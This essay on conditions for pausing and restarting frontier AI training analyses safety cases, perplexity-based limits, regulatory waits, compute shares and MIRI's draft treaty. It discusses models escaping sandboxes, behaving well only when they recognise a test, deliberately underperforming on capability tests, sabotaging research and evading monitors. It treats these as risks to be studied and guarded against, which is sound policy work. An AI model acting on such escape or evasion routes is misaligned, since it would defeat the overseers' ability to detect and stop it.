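If the restart test is to measure safeguards, assessors need a way to organise the evidence about them. One way is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe in stated conditions. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write safety cases for their regulators. In AI training, the activity might be a particular RL run on a named cluster, with models up to a stated level of capability.

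In a safety case, each of OpenAI's August requirements, on behaviour, containment and monitoring, would become a claim that somebody can try to disprove.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: the model will not try to leave its environment or deceive its overseers | Many tests with tempting targets, repeated on successive checkpoints | Signs that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, or one real attempt during the run |
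| Containment: a model that tried to leave would fail | Attacks on copies of the infrastructure by the strongest models available | A way out that needs only one fault, or a model in training that outgrows the attackers used in the tests |
| Monitoring: people would notice an attempt and stop it in time | Planted incidents, with a record of how many the monitors catch and how long each stop takes | Missed incidents, alerts that don't lead to a stop, or written reasoning that no longer reflects what the model is doing |

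The claims support one another, because serious harm requires all three to fail. Take some invented figures. Suppose the model tries to escape in one episode out of 100, one attempt in 50 gets through the sandbox, and the monitors miss one escape in 20. If these failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is

0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00001

per episode, or about ten in a run of a million episodes. If, instead, whatever gets a model through the sandbox also blinds the monitors, the last factor becomes 1 and the expected number rises to 200. An assessor should therefore spend much of the review looking for faults that would defeat two safeguards at once. OpenAI's configuration error in September was a fault of this kind within its containment, and the failed automatic stop shows why a good detection rate can't support the monitoring claim by itself.

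Even a sound case for restarting goes out of date, because training changes the model it describes. The case should therefore expire when the model reaches a set level of capability. The developer would save a checkpoint at that point, and assessors would repeat the tests before training continued. Approving the run in stages also makes each decision easier to reverse, and approving one stage requires less evidence than approving the whole run.

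A safety case may be unreliable because the developer writes it and knows what its readers want to hear. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki wants shared norms for red-teaming safety cases, or testing them for flaws, before anyone first uses the most capable new models. That helps only if the testers have time, access and no stake in the result. Mowshowitz also thinks a company could game compulsory risk reports if it wanted to. He says that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy a Californian law and kept another for its real decisions. A safety case should at least be harder to fake if the law or a contract specifies in advance which results would invalidate it.

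### Perplexity as a limit

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a limit based on a concrete measure. Their paper, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, responds to a proposal for such a limit. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, and he published OpenAI's scores as a start.

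Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The text consists of *N* tokens, and at each one the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The average of the negative logarithms is called the loss, or log-perplexity:

L = −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^L

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4 to the correct tokens in a four-token passage. The logarithms add up to −3.22, so the loss L is 0.80 and the perplexity is about 2.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.2 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, but no model can reach that on real text because some of what people write is unpredictable.

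The scores Pachocki gave translate as follows, assuming he uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The last column is the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Major skills in mathematics and cybersecurity appear below this | 0.80 | 2.23 | 45% |
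| A model that began to answer long-standing mathematical questions | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next new capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

The gaps look small, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear where. Pachocki argues that this uncertainty is a reason to use the measure. He doesn't know what will emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for it. A limit on general predictive ability would still apply if a new skill brought a danger that a list of known dangers would miss. He also expects that AI could bring a rush of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, which work on monitoring couldn't keep up with.

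He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. Eight days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and these limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if people could no longer understand it.

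The test for passing the first threshold focuses on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing. OpenAI's stated reason is that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. It also makes sense to start with monitorability because the other evidence depends on it. Good behaviour in a test means little if the model can tell that it is being tested, and Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing when someone is evaluating or training them. He also expects the main methods of checking alignment to become less reliable. A developer that can no longer tell what its model is doing can't establish the alignment claim in a safety case, and would learn of a gap in its containment only from the resulting damage.

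Nobody at OpenAI has said where the first limit should be. Pachocki expects surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, but he did not propose stopping there. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that the proposal gives no number or date. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the essay of 30 November does not name anyone to verify compliance or set a penalty for a company that crosses a limit. The essay proposes an agreement between laboratories and gives governments no specific role. As a restart condition, the proposal provides a scale and a subject for the first test, but does not specify the score required or who would judge the result.

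Loss per token depends partly on how a model splits text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens, it scores 0.80. If the other divides it into 160, it scores 0.65 and appears to have gone past Pachocki's window, although it is no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. Scores would still depend on the text used, but Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set.

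Post-training is a bigger gap. Perplexity measures pretraining and misses what RL adds, which Pachocki himself acknowledges, according to Mint's *Explained*. A model becomes far more capable when it reasons step by step, but its score doesn't change. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's own graph, though they are almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that developers could now create a superhuman AI researcher by post-training existing models, and that this researcher could then build smarter systems under the same limit.

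Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, which would make its perplexity infinite however capable it was. That trick would be easy to spot, but catching subtler ones would take auditors who could read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party does the judging, because a flawed standard can be improved once it exists.

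Anthropic's response was friendly but cautious. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which a complete system would have to make up for. I think he is about right. An assessor could use perplexity to tell when a safety case for a pretraining run has expired, but not to show that a model is safe to train further, and it is the wrong measure for RL.

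### A power to block, and a compulsory wait

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes letting the state decide whether a model's training may proceed. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Under his proposed law, developers would assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests. The authorities could block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Presumably a blocked run could resume under the same rule once the safeguards caught up. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the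 government could use this power only through a defined administrative process. The law would also place evaluators inside the companies.

Like OpenAI's proposal, this ties further progress to better safeguards, but the two differ on who has to act. OpenAI's thresholds would bar a developer from proceeding until it has shown that its safeguards are sufficient, whereas a power to block lets training go ahead unless an agency stops it. The developer would then presumably have to persuade the agency before resuming the run. Amodei has yet to say what the limits would be or which agency would apply them, so his plan leaves almost as much unspecified as OpenAI's, though it does identify the kind of body that would decide.

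The waiting period applies after training. A new frontier model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend this. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. He is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up the creation of the next, and there is some evidence for this concern. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

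The comparison with a control rod is good because a fixed wait matters more as the cycle gets faster. If a generation takes 180 days to build, a 14-day wait like Anthropic's adds 8% to the cycle, and the proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days adds 33% to 50%. If automation cut the building time to 30 days, Anthropic's wait would add 47% and the legal one 200% to 300%. If each model needed the previous one's help, a company could complete at most 26 generations a year under Anthropic's wait and four to six under the legal one, however fast the work became. Research would slow but not stop, because the older models would remain available during the wait.

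On its own, though, a wait ends on a set date regardless of the evidence. Humans get time to study the new model, but if they find nothing conclusive by day 90, the model goes to work on its successor. The power to extend the wait makes it a real condition. No outside agency has that power over Anthropic's 14-day version, although Amodei has said the company may lengthen it. Two weeks is also very little time to test a frontier model, let alone repair one. Reuters links the gap between 14 days and 60 to commercial pressure, and a law could close it because every American competitor would have to wait as well.

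### Captured, slow or mistaken regulators

Critics immediately attacked the plan for trusting the state too much. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the video company Argil quoted by Freedom Bunker, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He argues that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could shut it down, while large companies with many lawyers write the rules and shut out newcomers. Hot Air, which is openly hostile to Anthropic, predicts that the outside assessors would come from a network of groups tied to the company and its backers.

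Capture is a serious risk, but the alternative is to leave the decision entirely to the developer, which has an interest in restarting. A regulator captured by OpenAI would approve the restarts that OpenAI now approves for itself. It could also keep a rival's run blocked, which OpenAI can't do itself, so it is important that the pass marks are public and the same for every developer, and that a refused developer can appeal. Amodei's administrative process may be meant for such appeals. To address the complaint about assessors, the agency, not the developer, should choose and pay them, and it should exclude anyone with a financial tie to the company under review or to its competitors.

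The objection about delay is harder to answer. OpenAI's pauses each ended within six weeks, so an agency that took 90 days over each restart would have harmed the company more than either incident did, and might have led it to report fewer incidents. The United States could also lose part of its lead during the wait. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a single 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. He wants tighter chip export controls to protect it, and whether the United States could accept the delays from a national restart rule depends a good deal on whether those controls work.

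Setting the conditions in advance removes much of the delay. If assessors have already agreed on which attacks a sandbox must withstand and how quickly a run must stop, they can watch the developer's tests live and give an answer within days. The law should specify what happens when an agency misses its deadline. An understaffed agency will let unsafe runs restart if silence counts as permission, and will hold up safe ones if it counts as refusal. I would accept permission by default for an ordinary run, but not after an incident in which a model had escaped containment.

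Regulators will sometimes be wrong even with enough time, since they would be judging the same uncertain evidence as the developer. That is a reason to make their approval necessary but not sufficient. The developer would keep its own duty to stop, and Amodei proposes that a company that complies with the new rules should still be open to lawsuits for harm it causes through carelessness. The developer would then have good reason to keep looking for faults even after regulators had mistakenly approved a restart. A mistaken refusal would delay the developer and cost it money, but the developer could get it reversed by producing better evidence, provided it still had the chips and people to do so.

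Others think the plan errs in the opposite direction. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If it passed, no laboratory, auditor or agency could approve a restart for such systems.

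## Turning paused compute over to customers and safety research

During a pause, a developer can leave its chips idle, give them up, or put them to other work and return them to training a portion at a time. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published the most detailed plan for the last option, *How to pace the US frontier*, in August 2026. In July, it had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group calls its August proposals tentative. It wrote them in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace AI development.

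### What idle chips cost

Suppose a developer leaves 100,000 AI chips idle for six weeks, slightly longer than the maximum time OpenAI's largest run could have been on hold after the July shutdown.

100,000 chips × 42 days × 24 hours = 100.8 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, a common round figure, that comes to about $202 million, though current prices are higher. The table uses rental prices for 28 November from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). It also includes a second price for NVIDIA's B300 from the startup Liquid Compute. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* quoted that price in the same month.

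| Chip | Price per hour | 100,000 chips for six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Round figure | $2.00 | $202 million |
| H100 | $2.95 | $297 million |
| H200 | $6.88 | $694 million |
| B200 | $9.52 | $960 million |
| B300 (Liquid Compute) | $7.19 | $725 million |
| B300 (EconoTimes) | $10.85 | $1,094 million |

The two B300 prices are far apart, probably because the indices count different deals. For the H100 in mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. A frontier developer trains mostly on recent chips and rents in bulk, so $725 million is a reasonable estimate. It overstates pure waste a little, since an idle chip uses less electricity. A year earlier, when Liquid Compute put the B300 at $4.55 an hour, the same six weeks would have cost $459 million.

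Leaving chips idle would therefore cost a developer far more than the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July incident. OpenAI avoided most of the cost of idle chips in August by moving them from Astra to other models.

Renting out paused chips recovers money only if the developer can find customers. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, cites a report that Anthropic declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s and that SpaceX was offering them at around $5 an hour, against a market price of $6.53. If the report is right, the owner of a large block of chips should expect a discount of about a quarter, and perhaps a period without a tenant. Prices would fall further if every developer paused at once. The B300's rental price fell 7% in under a month when new US export rules left Asian data centres looking for American tenants. The top five developers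 together use a much larger share of the world's AI computing than those data centres, though probably still less than half, by Epoch AI's estimate.

### A full stop as a stopgap

The simplest of the plan's four options is to stop frontier training completely. The government would require every frontier company to use its computing only to run inference for outside customers and to leave any spare capacity idle, so no chips would be available for training. Inspectors would have little to interpret, since any other use of the chips would break the rule.

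The AI Futures Project intends this requirement only as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. The requirement has no restart condition of its own and leaves no compute for safety work. The group would like to reserve some, but doubts that regulators could distinguish safety work from capability research at short notice. If dangerous capabilities still seem far off, the group suggests skipping the full halt.

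A strict 100% rule would also have prevented the safety experiments that OpenAI relied on for its August restart. The company could have kept ChatGPT running but could not have used its own chips to test whether its sandboxes worked. A stopgap of more than a few weeks would need an exemption for such tests.

Companies could also have their best models generate a stockpile of training data before the stop. The AI Futures Project lists this among the option's biggest pitfalls, but replies that the companies would still be unable to do frontier training during the stop. That is true, but the data would be ready when the stop ended. How much they could stockpile depends on how much notice they get. OpenAI's pauses followed unplanned incidents, whereas a law with a start date some months away would give every developer time to build a stockpile.

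The other pitfall is that engineers would go on making inference more efficient. The same reply applies, but the size of this effect is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing did about 77% more agent work. At that rate, six weeks would add 7%, so the effect is small for a short stopgap. An RL run that resumed after a year could produce many more attempts on the same chips. Some of the gain probably comes from newer hardware, which no rule about software would slow.

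### Minimum shares

Under the second option, training resumes on a small scale. For example, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. It could use the remaining 5% as it liked, including to train more capable models. The government would keep measuring capabilities and adjust the shares.

The rule covers all computing because a limit on training runs alone would miss most of the research. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for only a small fraction of developers' spending on research computing, and the rest goes to experiments and other preparation.

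Anthropic's 2025 spending illustrates how severe the plan's shares are. Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference, so roughly 40% went to serving customers. The plan would have divided the same $6.8 billion into $4.76 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for safety research and $340 million for capability work. The capability share would have been about a twelfth of the actual research and training budget, although some of that budget must already have gone to safety research. Anthropic would also have had to find customers for 76% more inference.

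However, a limit set as a fixed share of compute rises as the developer adds chips. If a developer's fleet grew by a factor of 2.6 each year, 5% of it would equal 13% of the original fleet after one year and 34% after two. A company could therefore speed up its capability research by buying more chips and renting most of them out. The AI Futures Project mentions absolute limits as an alternative, and a pause of more than a few months would probably need one.

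To check the shares, auditors would work inside each company with access like that of a privileged employee. They would confirm that computing labelled as customer inference served outside customers, perhaps by comparing records of what the chips ran with customers' traffic and bills. Outside estimates could serve as a rough check on the totals, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) offers some for five large developers. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough. It would also like software that can prove what a chip has been running, but does not consider this necessary within one country.

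Auditors would have to monitor data as well as chips. A developer could sell inference to a friendly company, which would use it to generate and score RL attempts and then sell the best ones back. This would count as customer inference on paper but would produce training data. Developers would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customers' data or anything else they saved while serving customers.

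### Why publish the safety research

A company told to spend a quarter of its computing on safety will want to count as much of its ordinary research as possible towards that share. A regulator would find it very hard to object, because the company knows far more about each experiment and much ordinary research also serves safety. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, likes the idea of a minimum for safety but sees the same problem in defining what qualifies. People also disagree about what the share should fund, and one reader of the AI Futures Project's post wanted part of it set aside for studying whether the models can suffer.

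The plan avoids most of this by having auditors check whether the work has been published. A company that used its safety share for capability research would pay for all the computing and then give the results to its competitors. It could still do so, but it would gain little, and outsiders could see serious abuses.

Requiring publication makes some safety research less useful, because a company won't test its production code if it then has to release it. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5%, low enough to do no harm if all of it went on capabilities. Companies would publish all results, and all code apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any capability progress was published. Once the research was producing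 safety results without much capability progress, the share would rise towards 25%. A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

Security work would need wider exceptions than these. A developer can't safely publish an unrepaired flaw, such as the one OpenAI's agents found in September, and details of how a monitor works could help a model or an attacker evade it. Publishing capability findings also gives them to Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project defends a purely American slowdown partly by arguing that Chinese developers would have fewer American ideas to copy, and it limits the publication requirement to safety research for roughly the same reason.

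As an alternative, it would let the safety work stay private. Auditors would then judge whether the work was safety research, estimate how much the company's frontier models could gain from it, and set the share accordingly. This suits security research better, but it relies on the auditors' judgement, which publication was supposed to avoid.

### When a constant share slows progress

The authors' own main objection to fixed shares is that they add most of the extra time at the wrong stage. Suppose that four stages of progress, each starting with more capable AI than the last, would take 12, 6, 3 and 1 months at full speed. If the rule halves the speed throughout, each stage takes twice as long, which adds 22 months in total. Twelve of those months come in the first stage and only one in the last, when the danger is greatest and the AI available for safety research is most useful.

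Part of the answer is to start strict limits late. The AI Futures Project is confident that they make sense from about the point it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than their AI. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They used the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach such milestones, to project the effect of the compute shares from then on. They assumed that 5% of computing went to capability work and that spillover from the safety research was worth another 5%. In their projections, the shares still slow progress more than the plan's third option would at lower levels of capability, and less at higher ones.

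The other part is to raise the shares as measured capability rises. In the example above, stretching the last stage from one month to seven would mean cutting the speed to a seventh. Tying the shares to measured capability would give companies a reason to make their models do badly in tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having other AI systems review the company's research for signs that it trained its models to do badly.

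Time gained early still has some value. If a company can't protect its models, a slower pace at lower capability levels leaves competitors less to steal and gives the company longer to improve its security.

### Older models for AI research

The third option allows training to continue but limits which AI models can help with it. Companies could use a model in AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, a wait at least three times as long as the one Amodei proposed. If each generation needed the previous one's help, a company could train only one or two generations a year.

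A fixed wait matters little unless AI research speeds up sharply, so people who doubt such a speed-up have less reason to oppose the rule. The wait delays when a capable model could sabotage research or train its successor to serve the model's own aims. Models would also probably reach the public before they took part in the company's research, which would give people outside the company time to find the models' faults.

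Auditors would have to decide whether a given use of a model counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research if that didn't open too many loopholes. A reader of its post pointed out that it is harder to decide when a model has finished training, because developers keep adjusting models after release. If the nine months ran from the last change to the weights, a small safety fix would restart the period. If they ran from the end of pretraining, a company could add months of RL to a model that already qualified. A rule could allow small fixes and restart the period only when measured capability rises, but it would depend on the same tests as the rule on shares.

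The AI Futures Project recommends either the second or the third option, though it would allow a safety share alongside the nine-month rule. The second option offers a more gradual way out of a pause, because a regulator can change the shares by a few percentage points at a time.

### A cap on risk

The fourth option limits danger directly, while all these other rules limit something only loosely related to it. Outside assessors with an employee's access would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the government would combine their estimates, using the same weights for every company. A company might have to stay below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. It could go faster where it had a strong safety case, but would otherwise have to slow down or withdraw a model.

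Such a rule would reward precautions that compute shares don't measure. A company could meet it by using a safer method that needed ten times as much compute, or by withdrawing a misbehaving model until it understood the cause. Mowshowitz finds this option the most interesting, though he accepts that it is harder to carry out.

The figure of 1% comes from an example. The AI Futures Project supposes that, at full speed, it would take 18 months to get from Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might bring this down to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, each running a 1% risk in each of the 18 months, the total is close to that:

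1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 0.42

But regulation is supposed to make the process take longer. If it lasted 30 months, the same monthly cap would allow

1 − 0.99^(3 × 30) ≈ 0.60

Regulators would have to lower the cap to about 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. A total allowance for the whole period would be safer than a monthly cap, because it would not grow when development slowed.

Even 1% is enormously high, as the paper acknowledges. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and a 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour. It is also doubtful that anyone can measure such a risk. METR's existing report on risks at frontier companies gives no numerical estimates. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could press for high ones against a company it disliked. Compute shares are harder to abuse this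 way because they are the same for every company and an auditor can check them by counting chips.

### Authority and access

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose pacing today with almost no preparation. One reader replied that no existing law clearly allows it. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industry, but Congress wrote it to get factories to produce more, and this plan would use it to make data centres do less. The same reader thought a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another reader pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. A law passed that quickly could order the full stop, but it could not supply trained auditors or tested definitions of safety research.

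Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, prefers an industry agreement modelled on section 708 of the same act. Companies would get a narrow antitrust exemption to share safety practices, pay for outside assessors and coordinate delays. Such an agreement could start sooner, but it needs the companies' consent.

The auditors' access has the same weakness. The readers' example of an outsider with an employee's access was METR at Anthropic, and Anthropic can withdraw that access. One reader compared this with banking, where examiners have a legal right to enter. Without a similar right, a company could let auditors in while the shares caused it little inconvenience and shut them out once the shares began to delay a training run.

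The AI Futures Project wants companies and the government to try all four options now, beginning with a safety share of 5% to 20%. Its members disagree about whether strict limits would already do good, but all support the trial. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so hiring auditors and arguing over definitions during an American pause would use up much of that year.

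## Reducing the capacity to train until an international decision

The AI Futures Project's options all leave a developer's chips, staff and saved runs in place, so training can speed up again as soon as the rules allow. Some people who want a much longer halt see that readiness as a danger, because a programme that can restart within a month can do so for bad reasons, such as a new government, a shortage of money or a rumour about a rival.

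### The case against staying ready

The strength of this argument depends on how long the halt has to last. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped for weeks to repair known faults, so it made sense for them to keep everything else running. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a halt until researchers have solved alignment, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They fear that superintelligence, AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks, could wipe out humanity. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

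Small pressures add up over such a long time. Suppose the chance that whoever controls a halt gives in and restarts too early is 2% in any month. Over a six-week pause the risk is about 3%, but over ten years it becomes

1 − 0.98¹²⁰ ≈ 0.91

The 2% is invented, but the pressure is real. Idle chips are expensive, and Anthropic has already dropped its pledge to pause.

Reducing training capacity would leave time to reverse a bad decision to resume, though it would not prevent one. If a restart takes two years of rebuilding, a court, a new government or other countries can still stop it, but if it takes six weeks, the new model may exist before anyone acts. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

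Readiness to resume training also alarms rivals. If China keeps a full training team and a million chips waiting, the United States has to prepare for a sudden Chinese restart, and those preparations give China a reason to stay ready.

A country that gives up its capacity to train while others keep theirs risks losing its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They therefore want the United States and China to stop together and bring in nearly every other country.

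### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |

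The ban would have applied to leading models even in 2025, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips would reach the limit on further training in 17 minutes at the speed Scher and colleagues assume for the chip, so frontier reinforcement learning on existing models would probably have to stop almost entirely.

Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned run on a cluster below this limit would be impractically slow. Owners could keep their chips, but only in declared facilities. Inspectors would monitor how the chips were used, partly through cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If the inspectors could not rule out banned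 training, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The draft articles give countries 120 days to find and register all these clusters, but the appendix on finding chips allows two years for the smallest. The longer estimate seems more realistic, because clusters of fewer than 100 chips are hard to find. Those with more than 10,000 are easy to find, and according to the appendix, governments should be monitoring them from the first day.

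The agreement also restricts research, because better methods would let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Specialised uses such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery remain permitted. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, few enough to make this monitoring feasible.

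### Who could end the halt

The draft articles do not specify when the halt ends. The agreement has unlimited duration, and its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can amend it only by consensus. Other members may recommend changes, and the Council must hold a review conference every three years, but it does not have to follow anyone's advice. A technical body under the Council runs the inspections and sets the detailed rules.

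Elsewhere in the paper, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, while leaving the details open to debate:

- a strong field of alignment research that has solved problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a single development project under global monitoring

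World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

The halt could also end gradually. The technical body can change the computing limits without an amendment, unless the United States or China vetoes the change. Repeated increases could therefore reopen frontier training without a formal finding that alignment works. The technical body also decides whether individual runs can resume. It can pause an approved run that shows worrying behaviour until it considers the run safe, and a run that inspectors catch above the limits can resume only with the body's approval.

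Requiring two rival governments to agree protects against the impatience of one, but both could give in to the same fear. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. The conditions would be most useful then, so they should be in the treaty.

### Conditions from two public campaigns

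PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants a global treaty and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if someone could guarantee their safety, and the agency would have to approve large runs. The limit applies to any model that is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's cap, or that its developer expects to outperform GPT-4. Even controllable AI would need strong democratic control. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, PauseAI would never allow such training.

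The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. Its FAQ argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, a defence that doesn't work for a halt of unknown length. In October 2025, the institute organised a new appeal, whose signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

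The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, replaces the six months with two conditions. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only with "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement would not ban all frontier training, and it doesn't say who would decide whether the conditions are met.

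### Which conditions anyone could check

| Condition | How someone could check it | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety guaranteed (PauseAI) | Verify a proof | Whether the proof covers every danger that matters |
| Years of success in alignment (Scher and colleagues) | Keep a public list of problems and results | Whether methods that work on today's models will work on stronger ones |
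| Scientific consensus (Scher and colleagues, Future of Life Institute) | Survey a fixed group of researchers | Who belongs in the group, and how large a majority is enough |
| Public support (Future of Life Institute) | Hold polls or referendums | Which countries to ask, and in what words |
| Democratic control (PauseAI) | Examine the laws and institutions | How much control is strong enough |
| A globally monitored project (Scher and colleagues) | See whether it exists and admits inspectors | Whether it acts with enough caution |

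The monitored project and public support are the easiest conditions to check, but they are little help in judging whether training would be safe. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the institute's own polling, 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. This is evidence of support for a ban, but a decision to lift one would need a new poll, taken after the public had heard the evidence for restarting.

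Scientific consensus is probably the most useful of these conditions, provided the treaty defines it in advance. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. A treaty could require, for example, that 90% of a similar group put the risk from a named project below 1%. It would also have to define who belongs in the group, because during a long halt many frontier researchers will have left the field and those who remain may depend on the project for jobs.

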